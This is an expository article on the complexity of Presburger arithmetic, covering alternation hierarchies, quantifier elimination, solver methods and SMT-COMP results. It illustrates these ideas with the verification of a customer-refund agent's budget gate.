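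In 1980 Leonard Berman determined the exact difficulty of Presburger arithmetic. Haase (2014) explains in *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* that time and memory alone did not seem to describe the problem precisely, so Berman had to introduce a new measure, which also counts alternations.

A Presburger sentence is like a game between two players. The first chooses a value for each "there exists", and the second chooses a value for each "for every". The sentence is true if the first player can win whatever the second does. Berman considered the class of all problems that reduce to a game of this kind that takes doubly exponential time and in which the turn changes a number of times proportional to n. He proved that Presburger arithmetic belongs to this class and that every other problem in the class translates into it. The class lies between nondeterministic doubly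 exponential time and doubly exponential memory.

### Where towers of exponentials do occur

Oppen's upper bound on the time needed to decide a Presburger sentence has three exponentials, however long the sentence is. The time therefore doesn't grow as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the formula, as people sometimes say. A fixed number of exponentials grows much more slowly than such a tower. For example, 2^(2^n), which has two exponentials, and a tower of n twos both equal 65,536 when n = 4. When n = 5, the first is about 4.3 billion and the second has 19,729 digits.

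Part of the confusion may come from the title of Fischer and Rabin's paper, where "super-exponential" means doubly exponential. Another possible source is Presburger's original procedure, whose running time does grow as a tower of exponentials (*An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic*, 2024). That procedure relies on writing the formula as a list of alternatives. Each switch between "there exists" and "for every" introduces a negation that breaks this form, and rebuilding the list can make the formula exponentially longer again. Cooper's algorithm avoids the tower because it needs no such list, so the tower is not inherent to the problem.

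Some related logics do have non-elementary complexity, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide them. One is WS1S (the weak monadic second-order theory of one successor), the logic of finite sets behind Meyer's image of a computer that fills the universe. Another is Büchi arithmetic, which extends Presburger arithmetic with the relation "x is the largest power of 2 that divides y". Presburger and Büchi arithmetic are easy to confuse because Büchi's automata decide both.

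*The complexity of Presburger arithmetic with power or powers* (Benedikt, Chistikov and Mansutti, 2023) shows that the worst case depends heavily on how powers of 2 are added to the logic. If the extension only lets formulas state that a number is a power of 2, triply exponential time is still enough. The two older algorithms for that logic both had running times that were towers of exponentials, so here too the algorithms were slower than the problem requires. If formulas can use the function 2ˣ, such towers are unavoidable.

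| Logic | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Presburger arithmetic | At least doubly exponential, at most triply exponential |
| Presburger arithmetic with "x is a power of 2" | At least doubly exponential, at most triply exponential |
| Presburger arithmetic with the function 2ˣ | Non-elementary |
| Büchi arithmetic | Non-elementary |
| WS1S | Non-elementary |

### How long a sentence has to be

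Someone who needs to decide a 300-symbol sentence learns little from a theorem that holds for "sufficiently large n" and leaves the constant unspecified. Stockmeyer and Meyer raise this objection to their own field in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* and answer it for one logic.

They counted the gates in an electronic circuit because running time alone gives no bound. For sentences up to any fixed length, a program could store all the answers in a table and look them up quickly. The circuit must answer correctly for all sentences up to that length, and any stored table adds to its size. Meyer's image comes from their calculation that the circuit needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates for WS1S sentences of up to 610 symbols.

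The figure of 610 symbols is for WS1S and does not carry over to Presburger arithmetic. For Presburger arithmetic, Stockmeyer and Meyer use Fischer and Rabin's construction to derive the weaker result that the number of gates needed to decide sentences grows at least exponentially with their length. It could not grow doubly exponentially, since a table of all the answers is only exponentially large. Stockmeyer and Meyer believe that concrete results like theirs are possible for most of the exponential lower bounds in the literature, so it isn't safe to assume that the Presburger bound takes effect only at absurd lengths.

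It is also unclear how common hard sentences are. Stockmeyer and Meyer calculate that a circuit for deciding WS1S with fewer than 10¹²⁴ gates must give wrong answers for more than 10¹²¹ sentences of 610 symbols, which is a negligible fraction of the sentences of that length. They could not prove that even a small fixed percentage of sentences is hard, and they call the question "interesting, important, and wide open".

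### Which sentences are hard

The pessimist's second premise, the doubly exponential worst case, is true, but it describes how worst-case difficulty grows with formula length, so it doesn't settle whether any particular formula is hard. The sentences that Fischer and Rabin's proof identifies as hard describe Turing machines in the language of addition. Joe Shipman (2006) noted in *Hard problems in the theory of addition*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that these sentences are much longer than statements of famous open problems such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. He asked whether anyone could produce a short sentence about addition that even looked like it might be hard.

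A particular program can fail on a short sentence, as cvc5 did on the problem with coins of 3 and 5. But automata handle coin problems well, so the failure came from cvc5's method, not from the kind of difficulty that Fischer and Rabin proved unavoidable for every procedure.

The hard sentences differ from the refund conditions in structure as well as in length. *Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* notes that in Fischer and Rabin's multiplication formulas, the number of quantifier alternations grows in proportion to the length, while the number of variables in each block of quantifiers stays fixed. Haase points out in his survey that the high lower bounds require formulas with an unlimited number of alternations, which applications rarely produce. With a fixed number of alternations, the worst case falls by about one exponential.

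A company's policy usually grows without adding quantifier alternations. A new limit on refunds per customer or a daily cap adds constraints and variables to the verification condition, but every variable still comes under the same "for every". Even with hundreds of clauses, the formula for the budget has no alternation, and the formula for whether the agent can get stuck still has only one.

Some questions about agents do add alternations as they grow. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent can handle ten requests in a row, whatever the customers ask for. For every first request there must exist a reply such that for every second request there exists a reply, and so on, which gives twenty blocks of quantifiers. The doubly exponential lower bound requires this alternating structure, but a formula that has it may still be easy. For example, if one rule for replying works at every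 turn, an invariant can replace the chain with a claim about a single step.

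## How the cost falls when quantifiers are restricted

The refund agent's questions have at most one quantifier alternation, so their worst cases are much milder than the one Fischer and Rabin found. The severity of the worst case depends on the number of quantifier blocks (runs of quantifiers of the same kind) and the number of variables they contain. The results below, from Haase's survey, are for sentences that begin with "there exists".

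| Blocks of quantifiers | Fixed number of variables per block | Any number of variables |
|---|---|---|
| One | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Two | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Any fixed number k ≥ 2 | Complete for level k − 1 of the polynomial hierarchy | Complete for level k − 1 of the weak exponential hierarchy |
| Unlimited | Complete for Berman's class | Complete for Berman's class |

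An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. NEXP is defined the same way, but allows exponentially long evidence and exponential checking time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem.

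The two hierarchies can be described by games like the one behind Berman's class, but with a fixed number of turns at each level. Moves have polynomial length in the polynomial hierarchy and exponential length in the weak exponential hierarchy. At level one only one player moves, which gives NP and NEXP respectively.

Sentences that begin with "for every" belong to the complementary classes, whose names start with "co". In coNP, for example, a "no" answer has a short counterexample as evidence.

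### Only one kind of quantifier

Giving values that satisfy a set of constraints proves that such values exist. This works only if the values are short enough to write down, which isn't obvious when a variable can be any whole number. Itshak Borosh and Leon Treybig proved in 1976 that whenever linear constraints have a whole-number solution, they have one whose length in digits is at most polynomial in the length of the constraints. Joachim von zur Gathen and Malte Sieveking proved this independently in 1978. The existential fragment, which consists of the formulas whose only quantifiers are "there exists", is therefore in NP.

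For the refund gate, this means that any error in the budget test has a short counterexample, such as s = 450, r = 100 and n = 5. The proof that a correct gate has no counterexample may be long in the worst case.

The hard cases for this fragment involve choosing a combination of items. Suppose the shop has 40 open claims and wants to know whether some selection of them adds up to exactly $500. Each claim gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and one equation states the total. There are about a trillion possible selections, and the problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete.

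If the number of variables is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Hendrik Lenstra proved this in 1983 for constraints joined by "and", and Bruno Scarpellini extended it in 1984 to formulas that also use "or" and "not". Haase identifies the key observation as a limit on how many combinations of true and false constraints can occur. With two variables, each constraint divides the plane along a line, and 20 lines create at most 211 regions, compared with about a million conceivable combinations for 20 constraints. With three variables, the maximum is 1,351 regions. An algorithm can list the regions and apply Lenstra's method to each.

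The refund condition has three variables, s, n and r, so a longer policy about the same quantities stays in the polynomial case. Separate totals for a thousand customers would add a thousand variables, but each refund changes only one total, so the proof only needs to cover a single arbitrary customer.

### Hard sentences with ten inequalities

A sentence can be hard to decide even if it has few variables and few inequalities. In *Short Presburger arithmetic is hard*, Nguyen and Pak (2017) study sentences in which only the coefficients and constants vary. Kevin Woods had conjectured that, for any fixed pattern of quantifiers, a polynomial-time algorithm decides all such sentences. Nguyen and Pak proved that deciding sentences of the form "there exists, for every, there exists" is NP-complete even with at most 10 inequalities in 5 variables. Each further block of quantifiers raises the problem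 by one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The proof starts from a problem about regular sequences. Suppose an agent manages subscriptions, each of which charges the account at its own fixed interval a limited number of times. The problem is to decide whether any day in a given period has no charge. For one year, a program can check all 365 days. If the period can be arbitrarily long and is specified only by its first and last days, the problem is NP-complete.

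Nguyen and Pak encode all the subscriptions in a single fraction p/q, using continued fractions, which have the form a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)). If a line is drawn from the origin with slope p/q, the whole-number points closest to it on one side form a chain of straight segments, with the points on each segment evenly spaced. They choose the numbers in the continued fraction so that selected segments match the subscriptions' charging days. A fixed set of inequalities can describe the chain using p and q, however many subscriptions there are, so the formula doesn't need a separate clause for each one.

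Only the coefficients in these sentences can grow, so all the difficulty comes from the length of the numbers. With ten subscriptions described by three-digit numbers, the entries of the continued fraction can have up to 63 digits, and p and q are longer still. A policy with limits like $100 and $500 uses much smaller numbers.

Sentences with only two quantifier blocks are easier. Woods proved that a polynomial-time algorithm decides "for every, there exists" sentences if the number of variables and the number of inequalities are both fixed. Ravi Kannan had proved in 1990 that the number of inequalities need not be fixed if they are all joined by "and". Uwe Schöning showed in 1997 that if the number of inequalities is unlimited and "or" can also be used freely, deciding "there exists, for every" sentences is NP-complete with just two variables.

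### Removing a whole block at once

With unlimited variables, the difficulty of two-block sentences depends on how much a formula grows when an algorithm eliminates the inner block. Cooper's algorithm removes one variable at a time, and each removal lengthens the list of alternatives and enlarges the coefficients. Until 2024, every known elimination procedure needed doubly exponential time for a single block of "there exists" quantifiers, which Weispfenning had claimed in 1997 was unavoidable.

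Haase, Krishna and colleagues (2024) show in *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* that a single block of quantifiers can be removed in singly exponential time, contrary to Weispfenning's claim. They trace the error to a 1982 paper by Martin Fürer, which stated that formulas with any given number of alternations can define multiplication up to a very large limit. Weispfenning applied this statement to a single block, but Fürer's construction works only for certain numbers of alternations, which involve an unspecified constant, and doesn't cover a single block. Weispfenning's triply exponential bound for removing all quantifiers from any formula is a separate result.

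The new procedure relies on the geometry of linear constraints. Suppose the block is true when some values satisfy several inequalities, whose limits depend on variables outside the block. If fractions are allowed and there is any solution, there is one where enough of the inequalities hold exactly to determine it, as at a corner of a polygon. Solving those equations gives this solution as a linear function of the limits. If whole-number solutions exist too, at least one of them lies within a fixed distance of the fractional one. So whenever the block is true, it has a solution that is one of these linear functions plus a correction from a fixed list. The coefficients inside the block determine both the functions and the corrections, so the procedure can replace the quantifiers with a list of alternatives that is at most exponentially long.

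The software licence order shows this with one variable. The formula requires a whole number k of three-packs with x ≤ 3k ≤ x + 1. The lower limit gives the fractional solution k = x/3, and the useful corrections are 0 and 1/3. Adding 0 gives a whole number if 3 divides x, and adding 1/3 gives one if 3 divides x + 1. Cooper's algorithm produced the same two conditions. The procedure has an advantage when there are many variables, because it solves for them all together instead of eliminating them one at a time while the formula grows.

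A singly exponential increase is the best possible. To prove this, Haase and colleagues use the set of numbers that have a divisor between 2 and 2ⁿ − 1. An existential formula of length about n² defines this set. The set repeats with a period equal to the product of all primes below 2ⁿ, which is 210 for n = 3, 30,030 for n = 4 and about 200 billion for n = 5. A quantifier-free formula of length m can define only sets that eventually repeat with a period of at most 2ᵐ, so any quantifier-free formula for this set must be exponentially long in n.

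This explains the NEXP entry in the table. For a sentence of the form "there exists, for every", the procedure removes the inner block and leaves an existential formula of exponential length. Deciding that formula is an NP problem on an exponentially long input, so the original problem is in NEXP. Erich Grädel had shown earlier that such sentences are NEXP-hard even when the outer block contains a single variable. Since some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide all such sentences. For NP-complete problems, the same conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

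### Elimination by Gaussian methods

*Integer Linear-Exponential Programming in NP by Quantifier Elimination* (Chistikov, Mansutti and Starchak, 2024) presents another efficient elimination method. It adapts Gaussian elimination, which solves one equation for a variable and substitutes the result into the others. The algorithm turns each inequality into an equation by adding a variable for the difference between its two sides. It then guesses which equation to solve and, where necessary, a small value for that difference. Each sequence of guesses leads to a calculation of polynomial length, but there are usually exponentially many sequences.

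The calculation stays short because, as Erwin Bareiss observed, eliminating variables by cross-multiplication always produces a common factor. Dividing by it at each step prevents the numbers from doubling in length with every variable. For example, take three equations whose left sides are 2x + 3y + z, 3x + 5y + 2z and 5x + 2y + 4z. Eliminating x and then y leaves 14z. The 14 is divisible by 2, the coefficient of x in the first equation, so the algorithm can reduce the term to 7z.

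The method also handles formulas with the function 2ˣ. Adding this function makes full Presburger arithmetic non-elementary, but Chistikov and colleagues proved that the existential fragment is still in NP. A solution itself could not serve as the evidence here, because its values can be too long to write down. In the equations x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2^(x₁), x₃ = 2^(x₂) and so on, for example, the values grow as a tower of exponentials. Because the fragment is still in NP, searching for violations of a rule that doubles an agent's waiting time after each failure is no harder, in this classification, than searching with linear constraints alone.

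Mansutti and Starchak (2025), in *One-Parametric Presburger Arithmetic has Quantifier Elimination*, extended the approach to formulas that multiply variables by one unknown number t. A budget in two currencies can have this form. If an agent has spent s dollars and e euros, and a euro costs t cents, a limit of $500 becomes

100s + te ≤ 50,000.

The product te puts this rule outside Presburger arithmetic. But the rate t is the only multiplier, so deciding whether some rate and amounts lead to a violation is still in NP. Deciding whether a formula has a solution for every t is harder (coNEXP-complete). The theorem allows only one multiplier, so it doesn't cover a budget that also includes yen at a second unknown rate.

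### Limits on differences

Difference constraints, which have the form x − y ≤ c for a fixed number c, are easy to solve even with thousands of variables. Deadlines and waiting times take this form because they limit the time between two events.

To decide whether a list of difference constraints has a solution, an algorithm can build a graph. Each variable is a point, and each constraint x − y ≤ c is an arrow from y to x with length c, which may be negative. An extra point stands for the number 0, so a limit on one variable, such as x ≤ 7, also becomes an arrow. Adding the constraints around a loop of arrows cancels every variable and leaves "0 is at most the total length of the loop", which is a contradiction if the total is negative. If no loop has a negative total, the constraints have a solution.

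The refund condition contains the sum s + r, which is not a difference. Writing t for the total after the refund solves this, since r is then t − s. A violation of the budget by the correct gate would have to satisfy

s ≤ 500, 1 ≤ t − s ≤ 100, t ≤ 500, n ≤ 7 and t ≥ 501.

The constraint t ≤ 500 gives an arrow of length 500 from 0 to t, and t ≥ 501 gives an arrow of length −501 back to 0. Together they form a loop of length −1, which proves that no violation exists.

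The faulty gate tests s ≤ 500 but not t ≤ 500. The path from 0 to t now goes through s and has length 500 + 100 = 600, so the loop back to 0 has length 99. No loop has negative length, so the shortest distances from 0 give a solution, with s = 500, t = 600 and n = 7.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, performs this search in time proportional to the number of variables times the number of constraints. With 1,000 variables and 10,000 constraints, that is about ten million steps. The distances are sums of the constants c, so if the constants are whole numbers, the solution is too.

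Small additions to the constraints remove this advantage. The rule that two jobs must not share a time slot is written x ≠ y, which means "x < y or y < x". Fitting jobs into three slots under such rules is the same problem as colouring a graph with three colours, which is NP-complete. Solving whole-number constraints with coefficients is also NP-complete, even if each constraint contains only two variables, as in 2x − 3y ≤ 7, according to a result by Jeffrey Lagarias that Nguyen and Pak cite.

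### Allowing fractions

If the variables can be any real numbers, deciding whether a list of linear constraints has a solution is a linear programming problem. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves such problems in polynomial time, even when the number of variables is not fixed.

Part of the reason is that there is also short evidence when the answer is no. Whenever linear constraints have no real solution, we can multiply some of them by positive numbers and add the results to get an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. The negative loops above are an example. Whole-number constraints can have no solution for other reasons, such as remainders, and then such a sum may not exist.

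Formulas with quantifier alternations are harder over the reals too, although eliminating quantifiers is simpler there than over the integers because it needs no divisibility conditions. Fourier–Motzkin elimination, one of the methods in *Quantifier Elimination Meets Treewidth* (2026), removes a variable by requiring each of its lower bounds to be compatible with each of its upper bounds.

In November 2026, AI settled two old questions about linear programming. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released both results on 24 November. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) explains that the ellipsoid method performs more operations when the numbers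 in the constraints have more digits. Whether an algorithm could avoid this was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century. An earlier partial answer, *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries* (2024), covers constraints with two variables each, including all difference constraints.

The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The real solutions of a list of linear constraints form a polyhedron, and the textbook simplex method looks for the best solution by moving along its edges from corner to corner. Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps are always enough to get from one corner to any other, where n is the number of faces and d the dimension. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. That left open the weaker conjecture that some polynomial in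 n and d limits the number of steps. OpenAI's construction has a machine-checked proof in Lean and shows that no polynomial does.

This rules out a polynomial-time textbook simplex method. According to Huiberts, the result has little practical relevance, because the smallest polyhedron in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19) and real simplex programs don't follow the textbook description. For example, they slightly alter the limits in the constraints, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that a version that does this runs in polynomial time. The length of a path also depends on which steps are allowed. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves a polynomial limit for a kind of path that can leave the edges and cut through the interior.

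Neither result makes whole-number problems easier. If the problem is to make $27 from $5 and $8 gift cards, a linear programming algorithm can return 5.4 cards of $5, and a faster algorithm can still return a fraction. Linear programming had polynomial-time algorithms for 47 years before the new one, and the whole-number version was NP-complete throughout. The Hirsch result is about the length of paths between corners, and those corners can have fractional coordinates.

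Linear programming can still prove that a gate is safe, because a violation that is impossible with fractional dollars is also impossible with whole dollars. The refund condition passes this test, since no real number is both at most 500 and above 500. If the algorithm finds a fractional violation, it may be a false alarm, and ruling that out requires a whole-number method.

### Where the refund agent's questions fall

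The property "the cap is never exceeded" uses only universal quantifiers, so checking it is in general a coNP problem. With three variables, the check takes polynomial time. Once s + r is replaced with t, it only requires a search for negative cycles.

"Whatever the customer asks, some permitted action remains" has one alternation. If q is the amount the customer asks for, the claim is that

for every s, n and q with 0 ≤ s < 500, 0 ≤ n ≤ 7 and q ≥ 1, there exists an r with 0 < r ≤ 100, r ≤ q and s + r ≤ 500.

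The value r = 1 always works. All the constraints are joined by "and" and the number of variables is fixed, so Kannan's theorem guarantees a polynomial-time answer for longer versions as well. Giving the agent a choice between a refund and a replacement introduces an "or". Woods's theorem covers this as long as the number of inequalities is fixed too.

The problem gets harder when one action involves many quantities. Suppose the agent must divide a refund among dozens of accounts, each with its own limits, and the shop wants to know whether a permitted division always exists. The inner block then has a variable for each account, and deciding sentences of this general form is coNEXP-complete. The shop can avoid the alternation by specifying how the agent should choose, for example by drawing on the accounts in a fixed order. If that rule is a formula of linear constraints that determines every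 amount, the claim becomes "for every request, the division the rule gives is permitted", which has no alternation. A failed proof would show only that this rule fails, since some other division might still work.

Choosing the limits themselves adds another block. If the shop pays in gift cards of $5 and $8, it might ask whether there is a minimum claim c of at most $50 such that the agent can pay every larger or equal claim exactly:

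there exists a c ≤ 50 such that, for every q ≥ c, there exist x, y ≥ 0 with q = 5x + 8y.

This sentence has the same three quantifier blocks as Nguyen and Pak's NP-complete problem, and c = 28 makes it true. But questions about a fixed number of coins are an easy case, because Kannan found a polynomial-time algorithm for the largest amount that the coins cannot pay. A shop without that algorithm could try each value of c from 0 to 50, which replaces the sentence with 51 questions that have one alternation each.

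## What solvers do with linear constraints, and where they fail

Classifications such as NP-complete describe the hardest formulas of each kind. They don't imply the pessimist's third premise, that nobody can solve a problem with such a worst case at useful sizes. Companies rely on SMT solvers, which work on such problems. According to Anton's *Solving the Frobenius Problem in Z3* (2025), Amazon reported generating over a billion SMT queries a day in 2022, although not all of these concern arithmetic.

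An SMT solver returns "sat" if some values satisfy a formula, "unsat" if none do, and "unknown" if it stops without deciding. To check a gate, a verifier sends the solver a formula that describes a violation. An "unsat" result proves that the gate is safe, and a "sat" result comes with values that cause the violation.

### Finding the fault in the refund gate

Z3 and cvc5, two leading solvers, divide the work between two components. One searches through combinations of true and false values for the constraints, without using the numbers in them. The other checks whether any numbers satisfy the current combination.

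The faulty refund gate tests s ≤ 500 where it should test s + r ≤ 500. Write t for the total after the gate's decision. The gate either pays the refund or blocks it, so a violation must satisfy

s ≤ 500, t ≥ 501, and either (t = s + r, 1 ≤ r ≤ 100 and n ≤ 7) or t = s.

Suppose the search tries t = s first. The arithmetic component reports that s ≤ 500, t ≥ 501 and t = s contradict each other. The search records this so that it never tries the three together again, then moves on to the other alternative. Such records save a lot of work in long policies. With 40 open yes-or-no choices, for example, a contradiction among three of them rules out an eighth of the combinations, of which there are about a trillion.

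For the other alternative, the arithmetic component uses a version of the simplex method that keeps a value for each variable and repairs one violated limit at a time. It can start with every variable at 0. Since r must be at least 1, it sets r = 1, which makes t = s + r equal to 1. But t must be at least 501, and raising t requires raising s or r. The solver can raise s, so it rewrites the equation as s = t − r, sets t = 501 and gets s = 500. Every limit now holds, and the solver returns "sat" with s = 500, r = 1, t = 501 and n = 0.

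These values describe an agent that has spent $500 in zero refunds, which is impossible. The formula covers a single step from any state with s ≤ 500, including states that no run can reach. Adding s ≤ 100n to the invariant excludes this state. The new condition holds at the start, and every refund preserves it because no refund exceeds $100. The solver must then return n ≥ 5, and a real run can reach such a state, for example by making five $100 refunds before the extra dollar.

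With the correct gate, the payment alternative also contains t ≤ 500. This contradicts t ≥ 501, so both alternatives fail and the solver returns "unsat".

### When simplex returns a fraction

Simplex happened to return whole numbers in the refund example, but it can also return fractions. For a $27 refund made up of x $5 gift cards and y $8 gift cards, it can return x = 5.4 and y = 0. The solver then branches, running simplex once with x ≤ 5 and once with x ≥ 6, because any whole number x falls into one of these cases. The case x ≥ 6 fails because six $5 cards already total $30. With x ≤ 5, simplex returns x = 5 and y = 0.25, so the solver splits again, into y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1. After eight splits, all nine remaining cases have failed, which proves that no combination of cards makes $27.

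Solvers also use cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. For example, halving 2x + 2y ≤ 5 gives x + y ≤ 2.5. If x and y are whole numbers, their sum is too, so x + y ≤ 2. The new constraint excludes x = 2.5 and y = 0 without a split.

Branching may never stop if the variables have no limits. For example, the equation 2x − 2y = 1 has no whole-number solution, because the left side is always even, but it has infinitely many fractional ones, and each split only moves the solver from one to the next. A check for common divisors catches this example, but not all others like it. In principle, a solver can guarantee that it stops by searching only up to the known limit on the size of the smallest solution. But Bromberger, Sturm and Weidenbach explain in *Linear Integer Arithmetic Revisited* (2015) that these limits are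 so large that for many practical problems no solver could search the whole range in reasonable time. Developers therefore leave the limits out and give up the guarantee. The paper proposes an algorithm that always stops and applies the ideas of Cooper's algorithm only where the search needs them, which avoids some of the growth in the formula.

### Forty claims that defeat branching

A search that is certain to stop can still take far too long. Suppose the shop has 40 open claims, 20 for $100 and 20 for $101, and wants to know whether some selection adds up to exactly $1,950. No selection does, because 19 or fewer claims come to at most $1,919 and 20 or more come to at least $2,000.

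A solver that only branches takes a long time to establish this, because simplex allows partial payment of a claim. After the search has accepted or rejected any 19 claims, the accepted ones total at most $1,919 and the 21 undecided ones are worth at least $2,100, so simplex can still reach $1,950 by paying fractions of the undecided claims. No branch can fail before the twentieth decision, so the search must go through at least 2²⁰ failed branches, about a million. With 80 claims, 40 of each amount, and a target of $3,950, the same argument gives at least 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

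One cutting plane answers the question. Every claim is worth at least $100, so the selection contains at most 19.5 claims, and therefore at most 19. But 19 claims are not enough. This shortcut works because the amounts are nearly equal. The general problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no collection of shortcuts will be fast on every list of claims.

A program written for this particular problem could do without the shortcut. It could go through the claims one by one and keep a list of the totals it can reach up to $1,950, which takes about 78,000 steps for 40 claims. This method becomes impractical only when the amounts have many digits. A solver timeout therefore does not prove that the problem itself is hard, because another program may solve it easily.

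### How solvers handle "for every"

Solvers handle a quantifier in two main ways. They can eliminate it, as Cooper's algorithm does, or replace "for every r" with statements about particular values of r, which is called instantiation.

The question of whether the refund agent can get stuck shows how instantiation works. The agent is stuck if there are an s and an n with 0 ≤ s < 500 and 0 ≤ n ≤ 7 such that

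for every r, if 0 < r ≤ 100, then s + r > 500.

The solver first ignores the quantified line and picks s = 0 and n = 0. It then looks for an r that makes the line false, and finds r = 1. Any state in which the agent is stuck must satisfy the line for r = 1, so the solver adds the constraint s + 1 > 500. No s below 500 satisfies this, so the agent never gets stuck.

The number of instances the solver needs depends on which r it picks. If it had picked r = 100, it would have added s + 100 > 500, which leaves the values of s from 401 to 499. If it kept picking the smallest remaining s and the largest r that fits, it would need 100 instances to reach the same conclusion.

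Without limits on the variables, the process may never end. Suppose a solver has to decide whether some number c is at least as large as every number x. It tries c = 0, which fails for x = 1, then c = 1, which fails for x = 2, and so on. Substituting c + 1 for x would settle the question immediately, because c ≥ c + 1 is impossible. Cooper's algorithm supplies a finite list of expressions that is always enough. Habermehl and colleagues describe one form of instantiation, which cvc5's predecessor CVC4 used, as a lazy version of Cooper's algorithm.

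By default, Z3 treats a quantified formula as a game between "there exists" and "for every", like the one behind Berman's class. Anton notes that this method may run forever or return "unknown", although any "sat" or "unsat" it returns is correct. Every Presburger formula has a computable answer, even when Z3 returns "unknown". Z3 can eliminate the quantifiers instead, but doesn't by default because elimination is often too slow. Other solvers make different choices. *Automated Reasoning in Linear Arithmetic* (Felzmann, 2025) compared three families of methods and found that none is best on all kinds of problems.

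### Competition results

SMT-COMP is an annual competition that runs solvers on formulas "of practical interest". The 2025 round took 9.98 years of processor time (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*). The competition's QF_LIA category covers linear integer arithmetic without quantifiers, and its LIA category covers the same arithmetic with quantifiers.

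For QF_LIA, SMT-COMP (2025) tested solvers on formulas that have a solution, and solvers had to return values that satisfy them. SMT-COMP's *QF_LIA (Unsat Core Track)* (2025) used formulas without a solution, and solvers had to return a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. SMT-COMP's *QF_LIA (Single Query Track)* (2024) mixed both kinds, and solvers had to report only whether a solution exists. The time limit was 1,200 seconds per formula.

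| Category | Formulas | Solved by the best solver | Left unsolved by that solver | Most solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF_LIA 2024, mixed | 4,825 | 4,514 (OpenSMT) | 311 | 4,164 (Yices2) |
| QF_LIA 2025, with a solution | 4,158 | 3,975 (OpenSMT) | 183 | 3,708 (Yices2) |
| QF_LIA 2025, without a solution | 964 | 949 (Yices2) | 15 | 931 (Yices2) |
| LIA 2025 | 300 | 234 (Z3-alpha) | 66 | 230 (Z3-alpha) |

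The third premise is false as a general claim, since solvers decide most of these formulas within seconds. But in each category, the best solver could not decide some formulas in 20 minutes. How much extra time helps depends on the solver and the category. On the mixed QF_LIA formulas of 2024, OpenSMT solved 3,239 within 24 seconds and 4,514 within 20 minutes. On the LIA formulas of 2025, the longer limit let Z3-alpha solve only four more and cvc5 none. SMT-COMP (2025) also tested 44 QF_LIA formulas in a track for solvers that use many processors at once. The best solver kept about 127 processors busy on average and still left 25 formulas unsolved.

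Sometimes switching to another solver helps more than waiting. In 2025, cvc5 found a solution to one formula from the SMT-LIB benchmark library in about a third of a second, while OpenSMT reached the time limit without an answer.

The LIA results also depend heavily on which formulas the organisers select. In SMT-COMP's *LIA (Single Query Track)* (2024), cvc5 solved all 300 formulas. In SMT-COMP (2025), it solved 223 of a different set of 300. Z3-alpha, a variant of Z3 that uses machine learning to choose among Z3's methods, solved 234, the same number as Z3 itself.

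Z3-alpha and cvc5 both decided all 123 formulas in that set that have no solution, and failed only on formulas that have one. Instantiation may explain this, because a few instances can be enough to prove that there is no solution, while proving that there is one means showing that no further instance would exclude it. This pattern helps a verifier when the property holds, because the correct answer is then "unsat". When the property fails, the solver may run out of time before it produces the counterexample.

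### Where automata do better

Amaya, an automata-based solver, decided 190 of the 300 LIA formulas in 2025. It ran out of memory on 93 of the other 110, while all of cvc5's failures were timeouts. IMDEA Software's *Computing Lower Bounds for Presburger Automata* (2025) warns that automata can become "unpredictably large even for simple formulas".

In 2024, Habermehl and colleagues reported better results for automata on 372 formulas from the verification of real C programs, with a limit of 60 seconds per formula. Their program, which simplifies the automaton as it builds it, failed on 17, compared with 28 for cvc5, 31 for Z3 and 50 for the solver Princess. Without the simplifications, it failed on 73. Z3 and cvc5 were usually either ten to a hundred times faster than the new program or unable to finish. The new program also solved six formulas that none of the three SMT solvers could, so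 running it alongside them would solve more of the formulas than any one of them alone.

The differences are greatest on the group's 55 coin problems, where Z3 and cvc5 failed almost every time. Princess failed on only 13 and Lash, an older automata-based solver, on 9. Haase reported in 2018 that even on small coin problems, a straightforward automata program was orders of magnitude faster than Z3's quantifier elimination.

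Elimination can still be better than Z3's default method. Anton tested both on 54 coin problems, again with a limit of 60 seconds. Elimination solved more, used less memory and was up to ten times faster. For coins of 2 and 3, it reduces the three-block formula to the conditions that the answer P is at least 1, at most 2 and odd, so P = 1.

Anton also calculated Weispfenning's worst-case bound on elimination time for such a formula, which he took to be about 80 symbols long. The bound is roughly 2 to the power 80¹⁷²⁸, and that exponent alone has 3,289 digits. Yet Z3 eliminated the quantifiers in many of these formulas in under a minute. Length is also a poor guide to how hard a formula is to solve. In a test Anton cites, Z3's default method solved 64 formulas, with between 69 and 768 quantifiers each, in under 0.08 seconds, but the same method fails on most coin problems, which have only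 a few quantifiers.

### Numbers that wrap around

Presburger arithmetic has no largest number, but the integer types in most programs do. An unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, can only be between 0 and 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 usually gives 0.

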